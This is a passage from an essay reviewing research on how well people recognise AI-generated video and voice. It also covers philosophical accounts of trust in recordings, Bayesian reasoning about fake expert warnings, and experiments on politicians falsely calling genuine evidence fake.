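Newer models are not always more convincing. Viewers recognised about three quarters of the clips from Grok Imagine and Wan 2.6 as synthetic, though both models were newer than Wan 2.2. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* that face images from more recent and advanced models were not necessarily harder to recognise.

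Average accuracy was similar in other tests of recent generators, though most did not focus on speakers. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time, with a d′ of 0.66 and almost no bias towards either answer. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, found 60% accuracy among 87 people who watched historical, cinematic and natural scenes.

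The lowest figure comes from Runway's test of its own Gen-4.5 model. The company showed 1,043 people ten real clips and ten generated ones, and reported that over 90% of participants "could not reliably distinguish" the two. Average accuracy was 57%. To count as reliable, a person had to get at least 15 of the 20 clips right. Someone who was right 70% of the time in the long run would miss that threshold more often than not. If every participant had a 57% chance of judging each clip correctly, about 8% would have passed by luck, and 9.5% actually did. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether a skilled minority exists. According to TechRadar's *Most people now can't separate AI videos from reality*, participants did best, at 58% to 65%, on clips that involved faces, hands or actions.

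People can do much better when they have a genuine clip for comparison. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 observers saw a real and a synthetic clip one after the other and reliably picked out the synthetic one. They were most accurate when they could use the picture. Someone who comes across a single clip of an expert has nothing to compare it with.

Much of this research leaves out sound, although a spoken warning includes it. In Groh's experiments, adding sound to silent video raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Sound might help less now, given how well voice clones performed in Lavan's tests, but a generator also has to match the voice to the lips, and viewers may notice when it fails. Researchers would need to test complete talking videos from current systems to find out.

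### The pooled evidence

The results of individual studies depend heavily on which fakes the researchers chose, which is one reason to pool them. *As good as chance* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants, and some of the papers supplied several estimates.

| Medium | Estimates | Average accuracy | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62% | 38% to 83% |
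| Video | 26 | 57% | 48% to 67% |
| Images | 18 | 53% | 42% to 65% |
| Text | 15 | 52% | 37% to 66% |
| All media | 67 | 55.5% | 49% to 62% |
| With training or aids | 15 | 65% | 55% to 74% |

Diel and colleagues' intervals are too wide to support their description of unaided performance as "consistently at chance level". They chose that wording because every interval without training or aids includes 50%, but the interval for audio extends from worse than guessing to five clips in six correct. Lavan's ranges were narrow enough to support a claim of near-guessing. A shortage of participants cannot be the main reason for the wide intervals. Results probably differ between studies because some used obvious fakes and others used very good ones, so an average across them does not show how well people detect either kind.

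The same review calculates that people have a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake, which it calls worse than chance. This figure covers only the fakes, so a bias towards answering "real" can push it below 50%. In *As Good As A Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), 1,276 people judged images, audio and video with an overall accuracy of 51%. They called 39% of the synthetic items fake, but also 35% of the authentic ones, for a d′ of about 0.1. They tended to answer "real" and performed close to chance, but not below it.

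Half the items in experiments are usually fake, which might distort how well people detect fakes. Groh and colleagues tested this by making either 20% or 80% of the speeches fake. They found no statistically significant effect on how well people told real speeches from fake ones, though this doesn't prove there was none.

Diel and colleagues last searched for studies in October 2024, so their review does not cover later generators. Results from that period probably overstate how well people can now detect a competent deceiver's fakes. Shykula's viewers did worse on recent fakes than on older ones, and Müller's players did worse in 2026 than in 2021. A deceiver can also generate many versions and publish the best, whereas Runway generated each clip once and used the result. The recent video averages of 57% to 64% are no lower than the pooled 57%, but those studies used different clips and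 viewers, so they are a poor guide to the trend.

The evidence supports a weaker version of premise 1 than the usual one. Most people can do somewhat better than guessing on many synthetic clips, but not well enough to tell reliably whether a particular speaker is real. They can barely do better than guessing with some cloned voices and some videos made from a still image.

### Training and detection software

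Of Diel's averages, only the pooled 65% for training and aids has a confidence interval that excludes chance. It combines quite different kinds of help, including practice with feedback and advice from software. It also includes studies in which researchers altered the deepfakes to exaggerate their flaws, which is help that no ordinary viewer gets.

Training seems to help people recognise synthetic faces. Guo and colleagues taught people to look for specific flaws, such as malformed teeth or hair that merges into the skin. In an experiment with 524 participants, accuracy improved for most of the five image generators tested, and the 342 people who returned five months later showed no significant decline. Training on one generator's flaws generally helped more than general training, but it has limited practical value because viewers rarely know which generator made a picture, and the flaws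 change as companies release new models. Teeth of the wrong number or shape were common enough in faces from some older generators to be a useful clue, but the researchers found none in the 100 GPT-5 faces they examined.

It is harder to teach people to recognise synthetic voices. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, played 30 Mandarin speakers about 12 minutes of recordings labelled "human" or "AI". The listeners improved only minimally, but after the training the electrical activity in their brains differed between the two kinds of speech. They may have been picking up differences they could not yet use, and longer training or training with feedback might do more. Müller's players, who learned the right answer after every clip, went from 67% correct in their first five rounds to 71% after more than 15, and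 then levelled off. Some of that gain may have come from weaker players giving up. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, also describe the gains from short training in spotting voice cues as modest.

Detection software can be much more or much less accurate than people, depending on the material. In Pehlivanoglu's experiments, two programs correctly classified 97% and 79% of the faces, while people did no better than chance. Two other programs correctly classified 49% and 39% of the videos, compared with 63% for people. Müller and Choong's detector correctly classified 94.5% of the voice clips, but they warn that such detectors often fail on speech from systems they were not trained on.

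In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors. They asked volunteers to film themselves at home doing ordinary things, such as drinking coffee, and then swapped the faces with publicly available tools. People judged 78% of these videos correctly, and the detectors 54%. On more polished footage from YouTube, the figures were 74% and 61%. People's mistakes were mostly accepting fakes, while the detectors' were mostly rejecting genuine videos. A detector that makes this mistake would be a bad tool for showing that a real expert's warning is genuine.

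Groups did much better than individuals. Each home video had an average of about six human judges, and combining their ratings raised accuracy to 93%. Adding the detectors did not improve accuracy further on the home videos, but raised it from 89% to 94% on the YouTube footage. Combining viewers' judgements could in principle also help identify fakes among clips that thousands of people see. However, the judges worked separately, while online viewers can read each other's comments and copy each other's mistakes. The fakes were also face swaps, so the results may not hold for wholly generated scenes.

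Shykula's results suggest that whether a detector fails depends on which generators produced its training clips. Researchers often score a detector by how often it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine clip, so guessing gives 50%. Nine detectors trained on older face manipulations scored 76% to 94% on one of the earlier collections, but 44% to 70% on the recent clips of public speakers. After the team retrained the best of the nine on clips from one recent generator, it scored 93% or more on three of the four commercial generators. Retraining it on clips from two other generators made little difference or reduced its average score. A viewer who runs a suspicious clip through a detector usually cannot know whether its training covered the relevant generator.

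### Viewing outside the laboratory

As with text, people may do well in experiments partly because they are asked to look for fakes. In a study by Lovato and others, described by Groh and colleagues, people were first asked how likeable a video was and only afterwards whether the person in it was real. Their accuracy was 51%. Pehlivanoglu's experiment used videos from the same public collection but had people rate how real each face looked, and they reached 63%. The two studies differed in other ways, so the missing prompt may not explain the whole gap.

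*How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), an eye-tracking study, reports that merely knowing a clip might be AI-generated can turn passive viewing into a search for flaws. Where people looked depended more on whether they thought a video was real than on whether it was.

People also pay less attention at home than in an experiment. Cooke and colleagues imitated a social media feed that moved at about the pace of ordinary browsing, and participants could tell real from synthetic only 54.5% of the time, even for video with sound. They were less accurate when the speaker used a language they did not know, and older participants did worse than younger ones. People who said they knew a lot about synthetic media did no better than the rest. The fakes all dated from before 2023, so their quality is unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores.

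Outside experiments, a clip usually comes with an account name, a caption and comments, as Cooke and colleagues acknowledge. Most experiments withhold this information. It may expose a fake, but it may also make one more credible, since a deceiver can write it too. Familiarity with the speaker probably helps, as it helped Avi Loeb's fans to spot fake videos of him, but few experts are as well known as a president.

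A live call also lets people ask questions, but that did not prevent a fraud in early 2024, when a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer. This case does not show how often such calls succeed, because failed attempts rarely make the news. No experiments seem to have measured how often people notice a deepfake during a live video call, and Barrington and colleagues point out that most detection software cannot yet work in real time. Noticing a deepfake may not be enough to protect people, because in earlier research on telephone scams, cited by Bhatti and colleagues, people voiced suspicion and still did what the caller asked.

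## What a listener should believe when fakes cannot be told apart

A viewer who cannot tell a real expert from an imitation still has to decide how much to believe what the expert appears to say. According to Premise 2, knowing that good fakes exist gives the viewer reason to trust an apparent speaker less. Philosophers were working on a closely related problem decades before deepfakes existed.

### A real expert among imitations

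In 1976 the philosopher Alvin Goldman published a thought experiment that came from Carl Ginet. Henry is driving through the countryside and points out a barn to his son. The area is full of façades that look just like barns from the road, but Henry happens to have pointed at the only real barn. Many philosophers conclude that Henry has a true belief but does not know that it is a barn, because he could easily have pointed at a façade and been wrong.

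The same can happen with speakers. Suppose a site has 20 videos of an epidemiologist. One is real, and in it the epidemiologist correctly warns that a virus has begun to spread between people. The other 19 are perfect imitations that make false claims. A viewer who doesn't know about the imitations happens to click on the real video and believes the warning. The viewer has formed a true belief in a normal way, but would have formed a false one after clicking on any of the other videos.

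Matthews (2023) describes similar cases in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*. In one, a radiologist correctly reads a patient's scan as clear, unaware that a hacker has added fake tumours to all the other scans in the batch. This is less far-fetched than Henry's barns, because in the experiment it is based on, radiologists failed to spot fake tumours about 90% of the time, and still misdiagnosed 60% of the altered scans after learning that some were fake.

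Matthews then supposes that the hacker altered only one scan, a case on which two theories of knowledge disagree. Duncan Pritchard holds that a belief is not knowledge if it could easily have been false, meaning that a small change in the world would have made it false, however improbable that change is. People who believe that their lottery ticket has lost are almost certainly right, but a slightly different tumble of the balls would have made them wrong. Matthews argues that, by this standard, a single good deepfake among the videos a person might easily have watched can prevent them from gaining knowledge from any of the others. John Greco requires only that a person's way of forming beliefs be right almost always in their surroundings, so the radiologist with one altered scan in the batch would still have knowledge.

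Matthews objects that Pritchard's theory rules out too much knowledge, given how heavily people depend on online video. This is a better reason to hope that Greco is right than to believe it. Intuitions about the original case also vary, and several studies have found that some people will say Henry knows.

The dispute makes little difference to what a viewer should do. If one video in a thousand is fake and there is no way to tell which, the viewer should be 99.9% confident that any given video is real, whether or not that belief counts as knowledge. The barn case also differs from the situation in premise 2 because Henry has no idea that there are façades, so his confidence is reasonable even if he lacks knowledge. Doubt becomes reasonable once he hears about them, and how much he should doubt depends on how many there are.

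### How much information a recording carries

Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, offers an account that deals with degrees of doubt. Fallis argues that deepfakes threaten knowledge because they reduce the amount of information that videos carry. The definition of information comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, and Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, set it out formally. A recording R carries the information that an event S happened if the recording is more likely to exist when S happened than when it did not. The larger the ratio

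P(R | S) / P(R | not S)

the more information the recording carries. Fakes raise the bottom half of the ratio, because they produce recordings of things that never happened.

Fallis compares the effect of fake videos to mimicry among snakes. Coral snakes are venomous and have bright bands, and some harmless snakes have evolved similar bands. Where the harmless ones are common, the bands are a less reliable sign of venom, even though the coral snakes have not changed. Likewise, a genuine video is weaker evidence when good fakes are common. How much weaker depends on the observer, since a specialist who can tell the snakes apart can still identify the venomous ones.

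Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that deepfakes reduce the information in videos but doubt that the loss is serious. They argue that signals in nature stay informative despite mimics when sender and receiver want the same thing, when faking takes more resources than honesty, or when cheats get punished. They find all three conditions in photography. Families and newsrooms want accurate pictures, and photojournalists who doctor them face severe penalties.

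Their argument from cost is weaker now. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) explained that people trusted video partly because it was expensive and slow to fake. In 2022, a convincing deepfake still took editing skill and a lot of footage of the target. Now an openly available model can animate a single photograph well enough that viewers in Shykula's study could not tell the silent clips from genuine ones. Punishment and common interest still help inside a newsroom or a scientific journal, but they do little to restrain an anonymous uploader.

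Atencia-Linares and Artiga also note that mimics depend on the signal they copy. If predators stopped avoiding banded snakes, the bands would no longer protect the harmless ones. Fakers who want to be believed therefore have a reason not to make too many fakes. But some fakers may want people to stop believing anything on a subject, and they would gain from ruining the signal. In *Real Fakes*, Harris (2022) mentions actors who might mass-produce fakes to reduce trust in science or the mainstream media.

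### How common the fakes are

The first example concerns whether a clip is real. Suppose a viewer calls 70% of real clips genuine, but also 45% of fakes. That viewer would be right 62.5% of the time if the two were equally common, which is about how well people did in recent tests of AI-generated video. If a share b of all clips is fake, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

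P(real | judged genuine) = 0.70(1 − b) / [0.70(1 − b) + 0.45b]

For example, suppose 100 of 2,000 clips are fake. The viewer judges 1,330 of the 1,900 real clips and 45 of the fakes to be genuine, so 97% of the 1,375 clips judged genuine are real.

| Share of clips that are fake | Chance a clip is real if the viewer judges it genuine | Chance it is real if the viewer judges it fake |
|---|---|---|
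| 5% | 97% | 91% |
| 50% | 61% | 35% |
| 90% | 15% | 6% |

The base rate of fakes matters much more than the viewer's own judgement. When 5% of clips are fake, even a clip that looks fake to this viewer is 91% likely to be real. Someone with no ability to spot fakes could still be 95% confident that any given clip is real. Being unable to spot fakes is therefore little reason for doubt by itself. It means viewers cannot reduce their doubt by looking harder, but how much doubt they should start with depends on how common fakes are.

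Good estimates of that number are scarce. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020) cites a count by the security firm Deeptrace, which found 15,000 deepfakes online in the summer of 2019, 96% of them pornographic. The count doesn't include genuine videos, so it gives no base rate. Farid's estimate in CBS News, that half of widely viewed online content is fake, would put the viewer in the middle row of the table, but it would mean something different if "fake" included real photographs with false captions. A better estimate for expert warnings would come from a random sample of the clips that a platform shows under experts' names, with the experts identifying which are real.

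### When a warning may be fake

Someone who hears a warning mainly wants to know whether the danger is real, and the second example is about that. Suppose a person thinks there is a 5% chance that a chemical in the drinking water is harmful. If it is, a genuine expert warning appears with probability 0.5. If it is not, one still appears with probability 0.05, because experts make mistakes. A fake warning appears with probability f in either case. Genuine and fake warnings never appear together, so their probabilities add up, and the person cannot tell them apart. After a warning,

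P(hazard | warning) = 0.05(0.5 + f) / [0.05(0.5 + f) + 0.95(0.05 + f)]

With f = 0.05, the numerator is 0.0275 and the denominator is 0.0275 + 0.095 = 0.1225, which gives 22%. The second column of the table shows Fallis's measure, the probability of a warning if the hazard exists divided by the probability of a warning if it does not.

| Probability of a fake warning (f) | Information ratio | Chance that the warning is genuine | Belief in the hazard |
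|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 34% |
| 0.05 | 5.5 | 59% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 13% | 9% |

A small number of fakes does a lot of damage here because genuine warnings are rare. Genuine warnings appear only about 7% of the time, so fakes that appear 5% of the time make up about two in five warnings. Fakers would need many more fakes to reach the same share of weather forecasts, which appear every day.

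Belief in the hazard should never fall below the original 5%, however many fakes there are. It should be an average of 34% (the right level if the warning is genuine) and 5% (the right level if it is fake), weighted by the chance of each. A fake warning is not evidence for or against the hazard, so someone who learns that a warning was fake should return to what they believed before hearing it, rather than conclude that the water is safe.

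The calculation assumes that the person knows f, but in practice they would have to guess it. It also assumes that the two kinds of warning never coincide, which makes little difference. If they appeared independently and sometimes overlapped, belief in the hazard would be 22% and 7% instead of 22% and 9%. The assumption that fakes are equally likely whether or not the hazard exists matters much more.

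### Fakes aimed at a topic or a speaker

Suppose that a company spreads scares about a rival's products, mostly when the products are safe and real experts have nothing to say. If a fake warning appears with probability 0.5 when there is no hazard and 0.05 when there is one, the chance of seeing some warning is 0.55 in both cases. A warning then carries no information, and the listener's belief that there is a hazard stays at 5%. If fakes about safe products were slightly more common, hearing a warning would be a reason to worry less.

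Fakers can also make a warning more informative than the table suggests. Some channels imitate whichever experts are in the news to get views, so their fakes tend to appear when real experts are worried. If a fake appears with probability 0.25 when the hazard exists and 0.05 when it does not, a listener who hears a warning should believe the hazard exists with probability 28%, compared with 22% in the table, even though there are more fakes in total.

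Targeting also makes an average base rate misleading. Suppose 50 of 1,000 clips of experts are fake, but 40 of those imitate one famous virologist, who also appears in 40 genuine clips. Half of the virologist's clips are then fake, compared with about 1% of everyone else's. Using the overall rate of 5%, the viewer from the first example would be 97% confident in every clip that seemed genuine, but should be 61% confident in the virologist's clips and over 99% confident in the others. Even 61% may be too high, because someone who targets a particular person may make the fakes more carefully, and this viewer would then accept more than 45% of them.

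Harris reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. Only convincing and relevant fakes weaken a genuine recording as evidence, so the many pornographic deepfakes give people little reason to doubt a recording of a politician's speech. Harris argues that the threat depends on how likely such fakes are to appear, rather than on whether they already exist or whether people can make them. Looking only at existing fakes misses cases in which someone was about to release one. The ability to make fakes isn't enough to undermine trust, because anyone can lie and people still learn from what others tell them. Likelihood depends largely on motive. A video of a politician using a slur deserves more suspicion than one of the same politician uttering a platitude, though both are equally easy to fake, because hardly anyone would bother to fake the platitude.

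In the second example, f is a likelihood in this sense. It could be high for a warning about a contested product or an approaching election, and close to zero for a botanist explaining photosynthesis. It is well above average for YouTube clips of John Mearsheimer, who is often impersonated. Somebody has a motive to fake warnings on many of the subjects where a genuine warning would matter most.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

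Rini worries more that people will stop believing recordings than that they will believe deepfakes. People can trust each other's word partly because a recording might expose a lie, so Rini calls recordings an "epistemic backstop". Sometimes a recording directly corrects a false claim. President Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, and resigned within weeks of handing over a tape that proved he had. More often, and in Rini's view more importantly, people are careful about what they say because someone may be recording.

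Rini's argument depends on recordings being a different kind of evidence from testimony. Rini, who had visited a Greek temple in Sicily, once saw a painting of it and felt that something was off. A photograph showed that the painter had used an angle that does not exist. A painting is only as reliable as the painter, whereas a photograph is closer to seeing for oneself. Rini fears that if the public watches enough disputes over whether recordings are real, recordings will become just another form of testimony, as paintings are, and will no longer serve as a check on what people say.

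Rini argues that deepfakes are a harder problem than the doctored photographs people have known about and coped with for decades, because video is more gripping than a still picture and because deepfakes weaken the usual remedy. A sceptic used to be able to ask for a second recording of the same event, but a faker can now produce that too.

The backstop works differently for warnings than for scandals, because a recording could show that a particular expert had made a forecast but not that the forecast was true. Recordings also gave experts a reason to be careful, since anyone could replay a failed prediction years later. An expert who can plausibly disown an embarrassing clip has less to lose by exaggerating. If Rini is right, listeners therefore have reason to be less sure of the speaker's honesty as well as identity.

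Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, replies that recordings never had this independent standing. Someone who watches a video relies on people who film, edit and publish according to shared norms, just as someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it. On this view, newspaper readers trust photographs because news organisations punish photographers who alter them, not because altering them is hard.

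The history of photography supports this. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, whose photographs of ghosts were double exposures, the *New York World* asked who could again trust the accuracy of a photograph. Two years later, Eugène Appert sold pictures of Paris Commune atrocities that he had made by posing actors and pasting other people's heads onto them. Some footage of naval battles in the Spanish-American War of 1898 showed toy boats. Journalists in the 1880s used "fake" as a neutral word for a technique, and it became an insult only when they began to see themselves as a profession committed to facts. Habgood-Coote concludes that deepfakes make an already imperfect practice somewhat worse. If this much fakery made it impossible to learn from recordings, people in the nineteenth century could have learned nothing from photographs.

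Habgood-Coote is persuasive about where trust in recordings comes from, but less persuasive about how much of that trust deepfakes put at risk. Part of the argument was that deepfakes were hard to make and usually looked terrible, like the 2022 fake of President Zelensky whose head sat off-centre on its neck, but that is no longer safe to assume. The norms that made news photographs trustworthy also governed newspapers, which, unlike an unknown account, had editors and a reputation to lose.

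Still, if recordings become just another form of testimony, the effect on expert warnings may be less disastrous than Rini suggests. Habgood-Coote points out that one person's testimony can be checked against another's. Long before anyone could record a voice, readers relied on experts' printed warnings because they trusted the newspaper or journal that published them. For the same reason, a clip on a reputable broadcaster's own site can keep most of its value as evidence, while the same clip reposted by a stranger is worth much less. Harris compares this to trick-or-treating, where rumours of poisoned sweets are no reason to avoid the houses of people you know.

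### When doubt is warranted and when it is excessive

Premise 2 is true, but it justifies less doubt than people often think. Viewers have strong reason to doubt an unfamiliar account that shows a much-imitated expert speaking on a subject somebody wants to distort. They have very little reason to doubt an obscure specialist who appears on their own university's website. A viewer who applies Farid's 50% to both will be too trusting in the first case and far too suspicious in the second.

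A listener who refuses to believe anything that might be fake avoids some false beliefs but also gives up many true ones, and when the subject is a warning, those can be the most important. *Seeing is not believing*, an essay by Fallis, points out that nobody has unlimited time and energy, so people need some sources they can trust without much checking.

How much to believe a warning is also a separate question from whether to act on it. Suppose a water filter would certainly prevent a loss of $1,000 if the chemical were harmful. For someone who weighs average costs, the filter is worth buying if it costs less than $1,000 multiplied by the probability of harm. That limit is $50 with no warning, $340 after a warning when there are no fakes, $220 when f is 0.05, and $90 when f is 0.5. In the last case, seven warnings in eight are fake, but it still makes sense to pay up to $40 more than with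 no warning. Someone who ignored all warnings because some are fake would refuse a $100 filter when f was 0.05, even though it was worth paying up to $220.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga describe the same trade-off among insects. Some flowers without pollen imitate flowers that have it. If a wasted visit does little harm and a missed meal does a lot, pollinators do best to keep visiting even when fakes far outnumber real flowers. If the fake is a carnivorous plant, even a few may make it better to stay away. The finance worker at Arup faced a fake that could do serious harm, and ringing a known number to confirm the request would have taken only a few minutes.

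Checking a warning is often better than either believing or dismissing it. In the water example with f at 0.05, a check that settled who was speaking would move belief from 22% to either 34% or 5%. But checking takes time. In PBS's *On Settle In, Hany Farid and Amna Nawaz discuss spotting manipulated images*, Farid says that waiting until the next morning to find out what is going on is much better than being lied to for the 12 hours in between. That is sensible for most news and for a forecast about the next decade, but it would be bad advice for an order to evacuate. When a precaution is easy, people can take it before they check. For example, a person who sees a doubtful video about contaminated water can boil the water first and then look at the supplier's website.

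## The liar's dividend: calling genuine evidence fake

Premise 3 begins with the claim that interested parties exploit doubt about recordings. The simplest way to do so is to call a genuine recording fake. In a 2019 article on deepfakes, the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of this tactic the liar's dividend.

Politicians were calling genuine evidence fake before good deepfakes were common. When photographs showed police violence in Catalonia in 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, replied that he had seen fake photos dating from 2012. The American mayor Jim Fouts dismissed recordings of himself disparaging women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were authentic. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes both cases.

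The liar's dividend is what a liar gains by calling genuine evidence fake, beyond what a plain denial would have gained. A politician who simply says "I never said that" may also be lying, but that denial doesn't depend on the existence of fakes. People who fall for a deepfake make the opposite mistake, since they accept false evidence rather than reject genuine evidence.

People can also reject a genuine clip in good faith. In September 2026, a community note on X (a correction that users write and rate) wrongly called a video of the actor Mel Gibson fake. In the video, he criticised the Californian politicians Gavin Newsom and Karen Bass. Lead Stories' *Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake* (2026) traced the recording to the summer of 2025 and found that the media had covered his remarks. The note helped the two politicians, but its writers may have believed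 that the video was fake.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether the accusation is false. After riots in France in October 2026, President Macron accused foreign leaders of amplifying AI-generated images of the unrest. *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that he did not identify the images. An accusation this vague can cast doubt on genuine footage even if some of the images were fake.

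### When a denial should persuade

How far a denial should change a viewer's mind depends on how common fakes are and how often liars use the excuse. Suppose that people say "that's fake" 95% of the time when a recording of them is fake, and 50% of the time when it is genuine. If p is the viewer's confidence beforehand that the recording is genuine, Bayes' rule gives

P(genuine | denial) = 0.5p / [0.5p + 0.95(1 − p)]

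To take invented numbers, a viewer who is 99% sure the evidence is genuine should still be 98% sure after hearing the denial, so the lie has almost no effect. A viewer who starts at 90% should drop to 83%, and one who starts at 60% should drop to 44%. The same lie therefore becomes more useful as fakes become more common and viewers start out less sure.

Falsely calling genuine evidence fake becomes less useful as more people do it. If guilty people denied recordings as often as innocent people did, a denial would carry no information about whether a recording was genuine. Victims of deepfakes would then gain nothing by denying them either.

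### Five experiments on political scandals

Schiff and colleagues ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults to test how people respond when politicians falsely call real evidence fake. Each participant learned of a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Most read a text report, but some in two of the experiments watched a clip of about ten seconds. In most of the experiments, participants then saw either no response from the politician or a false claim, written by the researchers, that the report was untrue or the video was a deepfake.

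The false claims came in two versions. One used *informational uncertainty*, the idea that nobody can be sure what is real any more, much as Dastis had. The other used *oppositional rallying*, which blames the story on the politician's enemies, as Fouts did when he accused opponents of releasing phony tapes to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony.

The researchers measured support by asking people whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers varied.

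| Evidence | Version of the claim | Compared with | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Uncertainty | No response | +0.17 |
| Text | Rallying | No response | +0.21 |
| Text | Uncertainty | Apology | +0.10 |
| Text | Uncertainty | Plain denial | +0.06, not significant |
| Video | Uncertainty, 2021 and 2022 | No response | No significant gain in either year |
| Video | Rallying, 2021 | No response | No significant gain |
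| Video | Rallying, 2022 | No response | +0.14 |

After a text report, the gains were large for one short statement. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false claim. When the evidence was on video, only one of the four tests showed a gain.

The two groups read different claims, so the comparison doesn't establish that video is harder to deny than text. The politician told readers that a report was untrue, and told viewers that somebody had made a deepfake. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that the deepfake accusation is more elaborate, which may have made it harder to believe.

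The comparison with a plain denial comes closest to measuring the dividend in the strict sense. Its result of 0.06 is compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to a gain of about 0.15. The politicians clearly gained by lying, but it is much less clear that talk of misinformation made the lie more effective. Even this comparison could miss part of the effect, because plain denials may work better now that people know about fakes.

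Real denials might work less well than those in the experiments. Participants saw the politician's response immediately after the scandal, whereas in reality other people may reply first. In one experiment, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim removed the gain, although the gain was only 0.08. But the politicians had all left office, and a popular incumbent with friendly media might do better.

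### Whether denials work by creating doubt

Appeals to uncertainty should make people less sure that the scandal happened, especially independents, who have no party loyalty to guide their judgment. Rallying should work best on members of the politician's own party, who want a reason to stay loyal and may not need to change their view of the facts to do so.

The results only partly fit the predictions. Rallying raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's party and by 0.17 among members of the other party, but the difference between the parties was no longer significant among participants who had paid attention. Appeals to uncertainty did not have a larger effect on independents. The two versions therefore seem to have influenced much the same people.

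Three of the experiments that compared the claims with no response found no significant change in belief in the scandal. Their questions were ambiguous, however, because someone who agreed with "I believe the story about the politician" could have meant the politician's version. In the last experiment, the researchers asked whether the politician "really said" the words. Belief fell from 44% to 36% after the appeal to uncertainty and to 35% after the attack on opponents.

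The clearer question deserves more weight, so doubt probably explains some of the gain. But rallying reduced belief just as much as the appeal to uncertainty did, so a politician may not need to mention uncertainty to create it. Some people may also have approved of a politician who fights back, or wanted an excuse to forgive one they liked. Those reactions would help the liar without making anyone doubt recordings more.

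Trust in the media did not generally fall after a false claim. It was 0.12 standard deviations lower than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the media had the story right. A single denial is a weak test of whether fakes make people distrust everything.

### Later audiences and video

Schiff and colleagues collected their data between February 2021 and November 2022, when most people had seen few good deepfakes. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% over that period. The researchers suggested in Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* that growing awareness might change their result for video.

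Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, tested video again in early 2024 with 182 people in Germany, most of them students. Each watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or falsely called the video a deepfake. On a seven-point scale, people rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 after the deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology.

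This difference is very large, about ten times the gap Schiff and colleagues found for text between a false claim and an apology. However, nobody in the German study saw the video without a response. The apology may have hurt the politician by confirming the accusation, in which case the lie would look better even if it persuaded no one. The study therefore shows that lying can work better than apologising, but does not show whether it works better than saying nothing.

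The false claim made people more inclined to think the video was manipulated, by about one point on another seven-point scale. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that this added suspicion accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. Even after an apology, viewers of one clip were on average undecided about whether it was genuine.

Grohmann and colleagues offer a plausible reason why their German viewers were easier to sway than the American ones. Half the videos in the earlier experiments were somewhat familiar to participants, and people tend to believe what they have seen before. The German viewers did not know the politicians or the incidents. If this explanation is right, denial should work better against a new recording of an obscure person than against a famous clip.

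### False labels from a third party

A speaker can gain by calling a genuine recording fake, and so can an opponent when the speaker stands by what was said. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 Dutch adults a genuine video in which Frans Timmermans, then a senior EU official, called for joint action on climate change. Some then read an invented fact-check, which said either that the video contained inaccurate claims or that the "climate lobby" had used AI to make Timmermans say things he never said.

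Both versions of the fact-check made the speech less credible. In a pilot with 108 people, its average credibility rating fell from 4.4 to about 3.8 on a seven-point scale. In the main experiment, people who had read either fact-check still found the speech less credible three days later. A fact-check that arrived three days after the video also lowered the speech's credibility.

People found the deepfake accusation less believable than the accusation of inaccuracy, yet it did about as much harm. An accusation may only need to make viewers wary to do harm. Schiff and colleagues found a similar result for text reports, where alleging misinformation did not work significantly better than simply denying the story.

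The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. Three groups saw no label in the first round, and one rated the speech significantly lower than another, although both had seen the same thing. Chance alone could therefore produce sizeable differences in this sample, though the pilot reassuringly found an effect in the same direction.

Neither label reduced support for the EU's climate policies. The loss of credibility was greatest among people who already considered climate change urgent, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that these people cared more about accuracy, while sceptics already distrusted the speech. An opponent could thus weaken a speaker's credibility with a sympathetic audience without changing the policies it supports.

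### Real and alleged deepfakes in Sudan

Posts from the war in Sudan give some idea of how people judge such claims outside experiments. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied the most-liked replies to two posts on X, one about a fake recording and the other about a genuine one.

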